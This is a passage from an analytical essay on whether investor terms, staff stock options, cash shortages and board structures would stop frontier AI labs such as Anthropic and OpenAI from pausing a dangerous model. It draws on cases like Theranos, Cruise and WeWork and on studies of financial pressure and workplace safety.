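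The loss would be far greater if investors decided that the pause would slow growth permanently. If Anthropic grew at just under 50 per cent a year, its revenue would reach $250 billion in 2030. Rolfes's estimates imply that this revenue would support a valuation of about $550 billion. Lowering the expected growth rate from 62 to 50 per cent would therefore take $415 billion off the valuation, about fifteen times the cost of a three-month delay.

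A pause's effect on the valuation thus depends mainly on what investors think will happen afterwards. If a lab paused to repair one model and said when it hoped to resume, investors might expect it to return to its old path. They would have more reason to lower their forecasts if the lab said it couldn't make models of that kind safe, because the problem might recur with every later model.

Withdrawing a product could also make investors worry about costs. Rolfes estimated that Anthropic would spend 56 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. If it had withdrawn products that brought in half its revenue while paying for the same computers, it would have spent $1.12 per dollar. Investors could dismiss one bad quarter, but Rolfes's valuation drops to between $180 billion and $290 billion if computing costs stay so high that Anthropic keeps less than 35 cents of each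 dollar of revenue.

### Staff can leave, but investors cannot take their money back

Most of these losses would be on paper. A lower valuation doesn't reduce the lab's cash, and investors can't ask for their money back. They can make it harder for the lab to raise its next round, which matters more to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

Employees can resign, and they often hold stock options, which lose value faster than shares do. An engineer with options to buy 10,000 shares at $100 each would gain $500,000 by exercising them when the shares are worth $150. If the price then fell to $90, exercising them would gain nothing, while an investor who owned the shares would have lost 40 per cent. A rival lab can offer the same engineer new options at its own current price and, during a training pause, work training models.

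A fall in valuation can affect investors and staff very differently, as it did at the payments company Square. In October 2014 Square sold shares to investors at $15.46 each and promised them at least $18.56 worth of stock per share if it went public. Around the same time, it gave staff many options to buy shares at $9.11. A common rule of thumb, which subtracts that price from the price the latest investors paid, valued the options at more than $6 each. Gornall and Strebulaev valued them at $2.85. Square went public in November 2015 at $9 a share. The investors received $93 million worth of extra shares, but staff had nothing to gain from using their options to buy $9 shares for $9.11.

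A paused lab can try to keep its staff by granting them more shares, at the expense of its other owners, or by paying them more in cash, which Anthropic could easily afford for a few months. Those who joined early probably hold shares or options that would still be valuable after a large fall. A 2.8 per cent fall would cost someone with a $10 million stake $280,000, which is unlikely to determine where they work. A 43 per cent fall, as in the case of slower growth, would cost them $4.3 million. The newest recruits would be hit hardest because their options have the highest purchase prices.

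The need to keep staff can also be a reason to pause, since researchers who think a model is dangerous may leave a lab that doesn't. But for a lab with plenty of cash, the staff's stake in the share price is probably a stronger pressure than the investors'. The lab can run for a year without new investors, but it could hardly fix a dangerous model after losing the people who understood it.

### What changes when a company lists

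When a company goes public, its preferred shares usually convert into ordinary ones, and investors lose their liquidation preferences and anti-dilution protection. Investors can negotiate exceptions. In Gornall and Strebulaev's sample, 15 per cent of unicorns had guaranteed some investors a return at the listing, as Square had, and 24 per cent had given investors the right to veto a listing at a low price. Such terms would have made little difference to Anthropic's listing, because the offer price of $83 a share valued the company well above the $965 billion valuation in its last private round.

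If a listed company sells new shares at a low price, it dilutes all existing shareholders in the same proportion. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, reports a market value of $999.5 billion at a share price of about $75.61, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. If Anthropic sold another $50 billion of stock at $114 a share, roughly its price on the morning of 4 December, the buyers would own about 3.2 per cent of the company. At half that price, they would own 6.2 per cent. Halving the share price would therefore reduce the existing owners' stake by a further 3 percentage points and the paper value of their shares by about $750 billion.

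Anthropic's share price has moved a great deal since the listing:

| Date (2026) | Share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November | Opens at $111.50, closes at $97.17 |
| 20 November | About $86 |
| 24 November | Falls below the $83 offer price for the first time, closes at $81.91 |
| Week of 23 November | Lowest price, $73.85 |
| 30 November | Closes at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent in a day |
| 4 December | Reaches a record $124.17, then falls to $114.44 by 9.47 a.m. |

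The first day's prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the second day's from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026). Faisal gives the close on 24 November. The low and the rebound come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the last prices from *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

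On 24 November Anthropic's shares stood 34 per cent below their first-day peak of $115, although the company had not paused. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for that day's drop. In *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, Dina (2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery", though three investment firms remained positive about the company. Less than two weeks later the price had risen 68 per cent from its low. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggests that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that many funds copy, could push the price higher.

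With swings this large, a 2.8 per cent loss from a three-month delay would be hard to notice. Managers who didn't change course in late November could presumably tolerate that loss too. AiSeek also notes that the rebound coincided with a debate about proposals to slow some AI development, so talk of slowing down doesn't necessarily make share prices fall. An actual pause might affect them differently, and general market sentiment could have hidden any effect of the debate.

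A fall in one company's valuation can also make it harder for others to raise money. Investors often take a drop below the offer price as a bad sign, because banks usually set that price below what they expect the shares to trade at. Inquisitr adds that a long slump at Anthropic could have hurt private start-ups. If so, a pause that lowered Anthropic's share price might make fundraising harder for OpenAI, even if OpenAI hadn't paused.

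### Can a sought-after lab avoid all this?

OpenAI and Anthropic may never have to accept a full ratchet or a 2x preference. Goodwin expects the terms that sought-after AI founders have won to outlast the conditions that produced them. A lab that agreed to mild terms before a pause would keep them during the pause unless it needed new money. New investors could then ask for harsher terms, and a paused lab would be in a poor position to refuse.

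Eager investors also push up a lab's valuation, which leaves it further to fall. In a company's first large venture round, Carta puts a typical valuation at about $300 million for a company building general-purpose AI models and $55 million for one outside AI. The AI company could lose four-fifths of its value and still be worth more than the non-AI company, but its investors and staff would have suffered a disastrous down round.

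OpenAI's minimum valuation of $1.25 trillion for its current round would have to drop by almost a third to fall below the March valuation. But once the round closes at that price, any lower price in the next one will count as a down round.

A lab with enough cash can wait out a fall in its valuation. A private company has a down round only if it sells shares, so one that pauses for three months and raises money a year later may never have to reveal that its value fell in between. Anthropic can no longer hide a fall, but it doesn't have to sell shares during one. Waiting is harder for a lab about to run out of cash, and it doesn't help an employee who wants to sell shares now.

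A private lab that can't put off raising money may be able to disguise the fall. In August 2008, after several failed launches and early in a financial crisis, SpaceX got a valuation 36 per cent higher than in its previous round by promising the new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's real value had fallen by 67 per cent. A lab could make the same kind of promise to keep its headline price up during a pause. Its staff would bear the cost if the company later sold for little, but they might lose nothing if it did well, as SpaceX has.

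## Does financial pressure make companies less safe?

A lab with enough money to pause may still decide not to. Financial pressure may also lead a lab to cut its safety testing long before anyone proposes a pause. Frontier labs are too few and too young for anyone to measure how often either happens. There is more evidence from older industries, in the histories of a few notorious start-ups and in larger studies of workplace injuries, airline accidents and drug trials.

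### Theranos and the money from Walgreens

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, promised to run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In 2010 it agreed to offer them at Walgreens, a large American pharmacy chain. When the tests went on sale three years later, Theranos's new machine wasn't ready. The SEC (2018), the US securities regulator, says in its complaint against Theranos's president, Ramesh Balwani, that engineers instead altered other manufacturers' machines to accept small samples. Theranos's own devices ran only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on its menu.

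The launch and a cash crisis came within a few months of each other:

| 2013 | The blood tests | The money |
|---|---|---|
| July | Engineers begin altering other companies' machines | |
| August | Walgreens executives give blood at demonstrations, and staff secretly run some of it on those machines | Holmes asks Walgreens to pay sooner |
| September | The tests go on sale at Walgreens | |
| November | | Balwani tells Holmes that $15 million in cash is left |
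| December | | Walgreens agrees to pay its $100 million fee faster |

Walgreens' former finance chief testified about Holmes's August request, as Santos recounts in *Walgreens (Holmes Criminal Fraud Trial Update #10)*. The $15 million figure is from *United States v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and Balwani. Theranos was spending up to $2 million a week, and at that rate the cash would have lasted less than eight weeks. The SEC puts the late 2013 figure higher, at about $30 million including short-term securities, which would have covered only a few months. With either amount, Theranos could hardly have stopped to fix its machine without new money.

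It is unproven whether Walgreens' payments to Theranos formally depended on the launch. The contract, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Walgreen, Co. v. Theranos, Inc*, provided for an "innovation fee" of up to $100 million and a $40 million loan convertible into shares. It set no timetable or target number of shops for expanding beyond the first few. Neither the court's summary nor the SEC's complaint shows that any part of the fee fell due when the tests went on sale. The loan was closer to being tied to a milestone, because some of its terms, apparently those on conversion into shares, applied only once Theranos offered tests in 1,000 and then 2,500 shops.

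Walgreens sped up payment of the fee three months after the tests went on sale, and the SEC says Walgreens would not have done so if it had known that other companies' machines were doing most of the testing. Investors who also believed in Theranos's machine then put in more than $700 million over two rounds. Theranos had to refund the fee within 180 days if Walgreens ended the contract because the trial in its shops was unsatisfactory or because Theranos had broken a major term. If Theranos had admitted the problem in early 2014, it would have risked owing $100 million, about a year's spending, with little other money in the bank.

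Under these terms, honesty would have cost Theranos money, but the terms probably didn't cause the fraud. Holmes and Balwani were already making false claims about the technology to Walgreens in early 2010. The company had nearly run out of money the year before, so a shortage of cash may have prompted those claims too. But it can't explain what came later. After raising $700 million, Theranos could have afforded to withdraw the tests and repair the machine, yet it kept selling them until 2016. It also went beyond the window dressing Cornelli and Yosha describe when it told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, a year in which it received little more than $100,000.

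Lack of cash better explains the timing. A former Theranos scientist testified that Holmes knew about the machine's failings and went ahead anyway, according to KTVZ's *Elizabeth Holmes moved ahead with Walgreens rollout despite internal concerns*. With enough cash for a year, she might have waited. Walgreens' former finance chief conceded in court that the company knew the device was unfinished and might not get regulatory approval, Courthouse News reports. A partner that wants a product badly enough may pay to launch it early rather than slow the founder down.

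Some of the harm fell on patients. Walgreens alleged that 31,000 of its customers, or 11.3 per cent of those who used the service, received test reports that Theranos later voided (Drug Store News). One patient told the jury about a false positive HIV result. The jury nevertheless acquitted Holmes on the charges concerning patients and convicted her only of defrauding investors.

### Cruise and the payment for driverless cars

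Some of the funding for Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors bought in 2016, depended on a launch milestone. In 2018 GM announced that the Vision Fund of SoftBank, which later invested in OpenAI, would put $900 million into Cruise at once and another $1.35 billion when the cars were ready for commercial deployment. SoftBank therefore held back 60 per cent of its money until Cruise was ready to send out cars with nobody at the wheel, which was the most dangerous thing it planned to do.

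Cruise did so in San Francisco in early 2022, and its interim chief executive, Kyle Vogt, announced that it had "officially hit that milestone" (Robotics 24/7, *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*). But SoftBank did not pay. In March, GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself (IoT World Today, *GM Ups Stake in Cruise*). SoftBank kept no rights in the company, and the deal ended talk of listing Cruise on the stock market (Fortune, 2022).

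On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of not showing officials the dragging at first. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country.

SoftBank had been gone for a year and a half by then, so its milestone could not have rewarded anything Cruise did in 2023. The milestone may have hurried the 2022 launch, but the terms alone don't show this, and GM had its own reasons to want robotaxis on the road. The robotaxi's attempt to pull over was a technical failure, and Cruise's incomplete account to officials was bad judgement. It is not clear that the financing caused either.

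Cruise's experience after the halt is more direct evidence about the cost of a pause. GM at first kept funding a much smaller programme. In December 2024, 14 months after Cruise took its cars off the road, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis because expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. By then GM owned about 90 per cent of Cruise, which left the company few other sources of funding.

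Cruise stopped after somebody had been badly hurt and a regulator had lost trust in it, so this was hardly a typical safety pause. If Cruise had stopped a month before the crash to repair the same fault, GM might have welcomed the decision. A frontier lab that waits for an accident may face the consequences of the accident and the pause together, and outsiders will struggle to tell which drove its investors away.

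### WeWork, where nobody had to pause

WeWork rented offices on long leases and let them out by the desk. In January 2019, SoftBank invested at a valuation of $47 billion. That August, WeWork's prospectus revealed enormous losses and how much control its founder, Adam Neumann, had kept. WeWork withdrew its plan to list in September and also lost a $6 billion loan, which banks had agreed to make on condition that the listing raised at least $3 billion. SoftBank rescued the company in October at a valuation of about $8 billion.

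In WeWork's case, the financing terms did make things worse. One failed sale of shares cost the company at least $9 billion of expected cash, most of it because of a condition the bank had set. But the underlying problem came from management, which had promised landlords years of rent before it knew whether it could fill the desks, much as the labs have promised to pay for chips.

WeWork is a useful comparison because its collapse involved no safety hazard. Investors can abandon a fast-growing company within weeks over its accounts alone. If a lab announced a pause during such a collapse, observers would probably blame the pause for losses that were coming anyway. A lab that had tied a large loan to a listing date would also have good reason to keep quiet about a safety problem until after the listing.

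### Injuries when money is short

Companies make many smaller safety decisions, such as whether to replace a worn machine or spend a day on training. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used several methods to test whether money affects these decisions, with injury figures from the US government's annual survey of employers (Carrier Management, 2016). Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after an unexpected loss of cash. They fell after an unexpected gain, which is direct evidence that more money can make a company safer.

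Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies with cash problems often keep up their debt payments at the expense of "softer claims" that are harder to value or bring benefits only in the long run. A bank notices a missed payment the same month, while a missed inspection may not hurt anyone for years. In a frontier lab, chip payments would be like the debt payments, and another month of testing would be a softer claim.

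Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. Owners therefore lost money from injuries, yet companies short of cash still had more injuries. This weakens the argument that a lab will look after safety because accidents are bad for business. A company struggling to pay its immediate bills can neglect safety even when a later accident would badly damage the business.

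Employers report these injuries themselves, and a company in financial trouble may report fewer of them, in which case the true effect is larger than the measured one. Heavily indebted companies may also have older factories or worse managers, which could explain some of their injuries. The evidence from sudden gains and losses of cash is more convincing because a factory's age doesn't change as suddenly.

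Lenders who gain influence over a company can make it less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that after companies broke loan covenants, pressure from creditors to cut costs made workplaces less safe for ordinary employees. Some of this deterioration might have happened anyway, since a company that breaks a covenant is usually already in difficulty. But if a lab broke a covenant because it had paused, its lenders might press it to save money, and an obvious way to do that would be to cut the researchers repairing the model, whose work brings in no revenue during the pause.

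A similar pattern appears in the safety of airline passengers. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller airlines. Accidents are so rare that a few crashes can sway the results, and poor management can cause both low profits and poor maintenance. Still, Rose's result is consistent with the injury studies, and it concerns people outside the company, who would also bear most of the harm from a dangerous model.

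Financial pressure doesn't explain every safety failure. Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022) compared workers' COVID-19 infection rates across employers in 2020 and found no link with employers' financial constraints. Infection rates were higher where injury rates had been higher before the pandemic, even among sites of the same company. Existing safety habits seem to have mattered more than finances when an unfamiliar hazard arrived. A dangerous new model is also an unfamiliar hazard, so raising a lot of money might not make a careless lab careful.

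### Targets and booms

Companies with plenty of cash can still have targets to meet. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, combined injury records from individual American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were significantly higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. OHS Insider's *New Study Says Managers May Compromise Safety Due to Earnings Expectations* puts the difference at roughly 12 per cent.

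Injuries were highest at companies that could reach their forecasts with a little extra effort. These companies also increased employees' workloads and cut discretionary spending by unusual amounts. Financial weakness alone doesn't explain the pattern, because companies that missed their forecasts would then have had the most injuries. The study is limited because the targets were not assigned at random. A company that narrowly meets a forecast may have had a late rush of orders, and busy workers get hurt more often whatever their managers intend.

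Anthropic's revenue targets with Google could also tempt it to rush a model out when it is slightly short of one. A lab that was $200 million short might well release a model a week early. A lab $10 billion short would gain nothing by doing so, and a lab $10 billion above the target wouldn't need to. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell when it is close to one.

High demand can endanger workers more than pressure to meet a financial target. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that change for reasons unrelated to any one mine's safety. When the price of a mine's metal rose, its injury rate and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. When a mine got more cash without its own production becoming more valuable, its injury rate fell.

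Suppose a mine produces $1 million of ore a day and needs to close for five days to strengthen a tunnel. Closing delays $5 million of sales. If the ore price doubles for a few months, closing delays $10 million of sales, and the mine may have to sell that ore later at a lower price. The higher price makes the repair easier to afford, but it also increases what the mine loses by closing. Charles and colleagues found that the second effect was generally stronger. Some of the extra injuries may have come from hiring inexperienced miners in a hurry, though that wouldn't by itself explain why mines broke more rules.

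The same thing has happened to Anthropic on a much larger scale. Based on its sales, taking every product off the market would have cost it about $24 million a day in the last quarter of 2025 and about $185 million a day, nearly eight times as much, in the third quarter of 2026. But the company's cash makes a pause far easier to survive than it was a year earlier. It is unclear whether the higher cost or the greater ability to bear it matters more to Anthropic's managers, and the miners' experience is not encouraging.

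### Managers who will not stop

Drug companies face a decision much like an AI lab's, because they must repeatedly choose whether to take a product to the next stage. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared large, established companies with younger ones that had never successfully developed a drug. All the companies were publicly traded.

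The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I trials, which mainly test safety in a few people, to Phase II trials, which begin to test whether it works. Their Phase II results were much worse, and fewer of their drugs reached the next stage or won approval, which suggests that they weren't advancing more drugs because they had chosen better ones. Managers with only one promising drug probably kept going because they would have no company left to run if they abandoned it. Managers with several drugs in development were more willing to drop a poor one.

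Young companies with large cash reserves showed the pattern more strongly, so a shortage of money was not the cause. Instead, cash seems to have let managers continue work that their shareholders would have been better off stopping. Theorists of staged financing warn of this danger when investors pay everything upfront. The finding also means that Anthropic's nearly $250 billion makes a pause possible but doesn't make one likely. A lab whose future depends on one family of models resembles the young drug companies, while Google DeepMind, which is part of a company with many other products, is more like the established ones.

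The comparison has limits. *Organizational Scope and Investment* covers a small number of drugs, and the companies chose which ones to test. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which analyses more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, stresses that this choice depends on commercial considerations, such as expected profits, as well as on technical promise. A young company might sensibly test a drug that is unlikely to work if its market is large enough. The drugs in question were also mostly ineffective, which is a different problem from a model being dangerous. Regulators watch clinical trials and can order a company to stop one, whereas a lab's managers often decide alone whether to pause.

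Growing early can harm a company without endangering anyone else. *When do startups scale?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) describes a choice between the risk that a competitor will copy a start-up's idea while it waits and the risk that, by growing at once, it will commit its money to an idea that doesn't work. Lee and Kim dated the start of each company's growth from its first job advertisement for a manager or a salesperson. Their sample contained 6.3 million job advertisements from more than 38,000 American start-ups founded after 2010 (Strategic Management Society, *Ready to scale your startup?*, 2024).

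Start-ups that began to grow within six to twelve months of their founding were 20 to 40 per cent more likely to fail. Lee and Kim found no evidence that growing early led to a profitable sale or listing (Knowledge at Wharton). The early growers were also less likely to have run controlled experiments on their products, which suggests that they moved quickly instead of testing. However, founders choose when to grow, and impatient founders may fail more often for other reasons.

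OpenAI and Anthropic grew past this stage years ago, but the study is still relevant to the fear that a lab that waits will lose to a competitor that doesn't. Among ordinary start-ups, committing too early seems to have been more dangerous than waiting. Frontier AI could be an exception if customers really leave within weeks for a better model.

### Do venture investors want more risk?

Most of these studies attribute the problem to managers, but Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture investors want founders to take extreme risks. A few huge successes produce most of a venture fund's profit, so a modestly successful company is worth little more to the fund than one that fails.

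Suppose an investor owns 80 per cent of each of 20 start-ups, and each founder owns the rest. If a founder is careful, the company will certainly be worth $1.5 billion. If the founder gambles, it has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $20 billion and a 90 per cent chance of being worth nothing. The investor's shares are worth $24 billion in total if all the founders are careful and an average of $32 billion if they all gamble. With 20 gambles, the investor also has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

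A founder has only one company, so if being careful brings $300 million for certain and gambling brings nothing nine times out of ten, most people would take the $300 million. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors use an unwritten bargain to persuade founders to gamble. A founder who gambles can sell some shares early if the company grows, will probably keep the job if it struggles, and can expect a soft landing if it fails, for example when another company buys it for its staff. A reputation for treating founders well helps an investor invest in good companies at a better price, but the investor then supervises them less than it should.

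Suppose each gamble also does an average of $1 billion of damage to outsiders, who never agreed to the bargain. The gamble is then worth $2 billion to the owners but only $1 billion to everyone combined. The careful strategy is worth $1.5 billion by either measure, yet the investor still prefers the gamble. A related article, *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* (Wansley and Broughman, 2023), names Uber, WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as companies whose investors were unable or unwilling to prevent misconduct.

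One reply comes from the older view of venture capital, in which investors worry mainly about incompetent or dishonest founders, so they bargain for board seats and replace the founder if necessary. The contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg collected contain many such rights, and Gompers found that investors monitored companies most closely when they had the most to learn about them. Broughman and Wansley accept that investors are supposed to behave this way, but think many have stopped doing so. The two earlier studies use data from the last century, so they can't settle what investors do now.

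Founders may also have gained control simply because many investors were competing for their companies. Founders in that position can ask for mild terms whether or not they intend to take big risks. Goodwin's account of recent AI deals fits this explanation as well as it fits an unwritten bargain. If founders hold the power, investors can't force them to make unsafe choices or stop them from doing so.

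The drug trials raise a different objection, because managers there continued poor projects against their shareholders' interests without needing any inducement. More supervision by shareholders would have stopped more drugs. Lee and Kim's data don't obviously support the gambling strategy either, since start-ups that grew early failed more often and were no more likely to be acquired or go public. But a venture fund needs only one enormous success, which an average across 38,000 companies could easily obscure.

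The argument also weakens as a company grows. An investor who bought Anthropic shares at the $965 billion valuation would need the company to be worth more than $19 trillion to make twenty times the money. Large diversified funds have a financial reason to want the lab to be careful, because their other shares would lose value if a model damaged power grids or banks. This reason is weak if the damage falls on people whose losses don't affect share prices. The founders of a small new lab whose investors hope for a hundredfold return are still close to the situation Broughman and Wansley describe.

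### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

Lawyers and journalists examined Theranos's bank balance because the company had committed fraud. Nobody has similarly studied all the start-ups that came within eight weeks of running out of cash, held back an unfinished product and then recovered or quietly closed. Suppose a thousand companies got that close and three of them faked their results. Someone who read only about those three would think a cash crisis almost always leads to fraud, when the true rate was 0.3 per cent. The three famous cases can show how financial pressure can make a company less safe, but not how often it does.

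The larger samples avoid that problem, but much of the best evidence comes from publicly traded companies. Caskey and Ozel's result depends on analysts publishing forecasts, so it applies much better to Anthropic since its listing than to OpenAI. Analyst coverage also has benefits. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, find fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. Those companies also invest more in safety and are more likely to tie part of the chief executive's pay to it.

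The two findings are compatible. A company with many analysts may be safer in most quarters and still cut corners in the one where it is about to narrowly miss its earnings forecast. Analysts may also prefer to follow companies that are already well run, although Bradley and colleagues tried to rule that out. For a listed lab, the danger is probably greatest in the last weeks before it reports its results. Setting release dates without regard to the financial calendar would reduce that danger.

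The two leading labs also face different financial pressures. OpenAI, with its heavy losses and trouble raising money, looks more like the indebted companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample. Anthropic has far more cash than it needs for a short pause, so the results on cash shortages barely apply to it. It looks more like a mine in a boom or a drug company with plenty of cash and one product. More money would probably make OpenAI somewhat safer, but the same studies give little reason to expect that another $50 billion would make Anthropic safer.

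Workplace injuries differ from AI accidents in ways that make any estimate of the effect's size at AI labs unreliable. Injuries are frequent and mostly small, and they soon cost the employer money through lost work and insurance. The worst accidents that labs worry about have never happened, and people outside the lab would suffer most of the damage. That should make a lab more willing than a factory owner to take the risk. But regulators and newspapers watch OpenAI's releases much more closely than a typical factory's injury records, where outsiders may not notice a 12 per cent rise.

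Another difference is that none of the companies in the injury studies had to choose between closing for three months and carrying on. Their managers raised workloads and trimmed budgets, and injuries followed. The argument that financing stops a lab from pausing assumes the lab already knows its model is dangerous. But a lab under pressure might give its testers four days instead of four weeks, and they might miss the problem. The lab would then see no reason to pause, even if it had two years of cash in the bank and every legal right to do so.

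## Who has the power to pause a lab

If testers find a danger, someone still has to order the pause. Whether the cost of pausing deters the lab depends on what that person stands to lose and who can make them back down.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, actual control over the decision. In their model, a superior who knows too little to choose will accept a subordinate's recommendation if their interests are close enough, which gives the subordinate real authority.

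Let E be the chance that a lab's board finds out for itself whether a model is dangerous, and e the chance that its managers do. The board has real authority when it finds out, with probability E. The managers have it when they find out and the board doesn't, with probability (1 − E) × e. If the board finds out 20 per cent of the time and the managers 90 per cent, the managers effectively decide 72 per cent of cases, although the board could overrule them in every one. If the board hires its own testers and finds out 60 per cent of the time, the managers' share falls to 36 per cent.

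A well-informed board can still lack real authority if it depends on other people for money, staff or computing power. Different people can obstruct different decisions:

| Decision | Who usually has the right to make it | Who can make it hard to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Managers, or the board by instructing them | Engineers who could do the same work elsewhere |
| Withhold or withdraw a model | Managers or the board, and at OpenAI a safety committee | Customers and business partners with contracts |
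| Replace the chief executive | The board | Staff and investors who support the chief executive |
| Accept new finance | The board, sometimes with shareholders' approval | Investors, who can refuse to pay |

A board may have to replace the chief executive if managers refuse to pause. New finance matters only once a pause outlasts the lab's cash.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's board has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four, and a general vote of shareholders elects the other three. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a single founders' share, called Class F, carries 50.1 per cent of that general vote. The seven co-founders hold this share through a company of their own, so a majority of them can fill all three seats. The Class A shares that the public can buy together carry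 the other 49.9 per cent.

The founders' share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by selling new stock. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree how to use the share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. A Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), reports that a founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say, but can lose that say by selling too many. The founders therefore can't sell all their shares before a pause and still control the vote.

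In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. Neil Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. The trustees choose their successors for renewable one-year terms after notifying the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story.

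None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of a former White House official and the chief executive of Novartis, whose industry at least has long experience of stopping products that turn out to be unsafe. The trust and the committee probably depend on Anthropic's managers for most of what they know about a new model, which gives the managers much of what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority".

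The October filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Accounts differ on whether they can veto anything. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that they can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. *AI Governance*, by the venture fund Variant, finds no apparent right to block a release or a transaction. The charter that applied before the listing may hold part of the answer. It required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops's *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The trust's directors would then have had time to vote against them.

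The trust could force a pause on unwilling managers only through its four directors, whom it can also remove, as Anthropic states in its registration statement. All four would need to vote together, because the other three directors need only one of them for a majority. The trust can therefore lose control if one of its seats is empty. In early October one of the four was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break a tie.

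### Large investors without votes

After the listing and the private sale, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. Both hold non-voting Class N shares, which were also sold in the private sale and earn the same profits as Class A shares. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, but the buyer would get only part of the public's 49.9 per cent.

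Rijo reports that Amazon has also accepted a 12 per cent cap on its stake. That is hard to reconcile with 14.6 per cent unless the two figures are based on different share counts, for example with and without staff's unexercised options, or the cap has exceptions. The discrepancy makes little difference to a pause, because more non-voting shares would give Amazon no more say in one.

Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through their rights under its financing and lease contracts. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Google now has less of this leverage because it bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which cut the money it can still withhold from $20 billion to $10 billion.

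### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic gave a supermajority of its shareholders the power to override the trust in case the design proved faulty. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's legal advisers, explains that the required proportion grows over time as the company's technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic hasn't published the proportion. The charter in force before the listing didn't contain the override, so loops infers that it must be in the trust's agreement, which is secret.

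Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which are worth nothing and carry votes only on a few specified matters. Anthropic says Amazon and Google could not overrule the trust because their shares have no votes. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards the supermajority, public shareholders couldn't overrule it without the founders either.

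Anthropic is therefore much freer to pause when its founders want to than when they don't. The founders hold the top management jobs, three board seats and most of the general vote, so a pension fund that disliked a pause could sell its shares but couldn't outvote them. It would also struggle to claim it wasn't warned, because the company told investors that its governance could produce decisions that "conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". The trust's directors could in theory dismiss Dario Amodei for pausing, but that would be an odd choice for a body set up to protect the public.

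If the trust favours a pause and the founders don't, the trust's directors would have to impose one on the people who run the company. The founders could appeal to staff, many of whom own shares or options that a pause might make less valuable. Together, the founders and staff might have enough votes to strip the trust of its powers. What happened at OpenAI suggests they might not need the votes.

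### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

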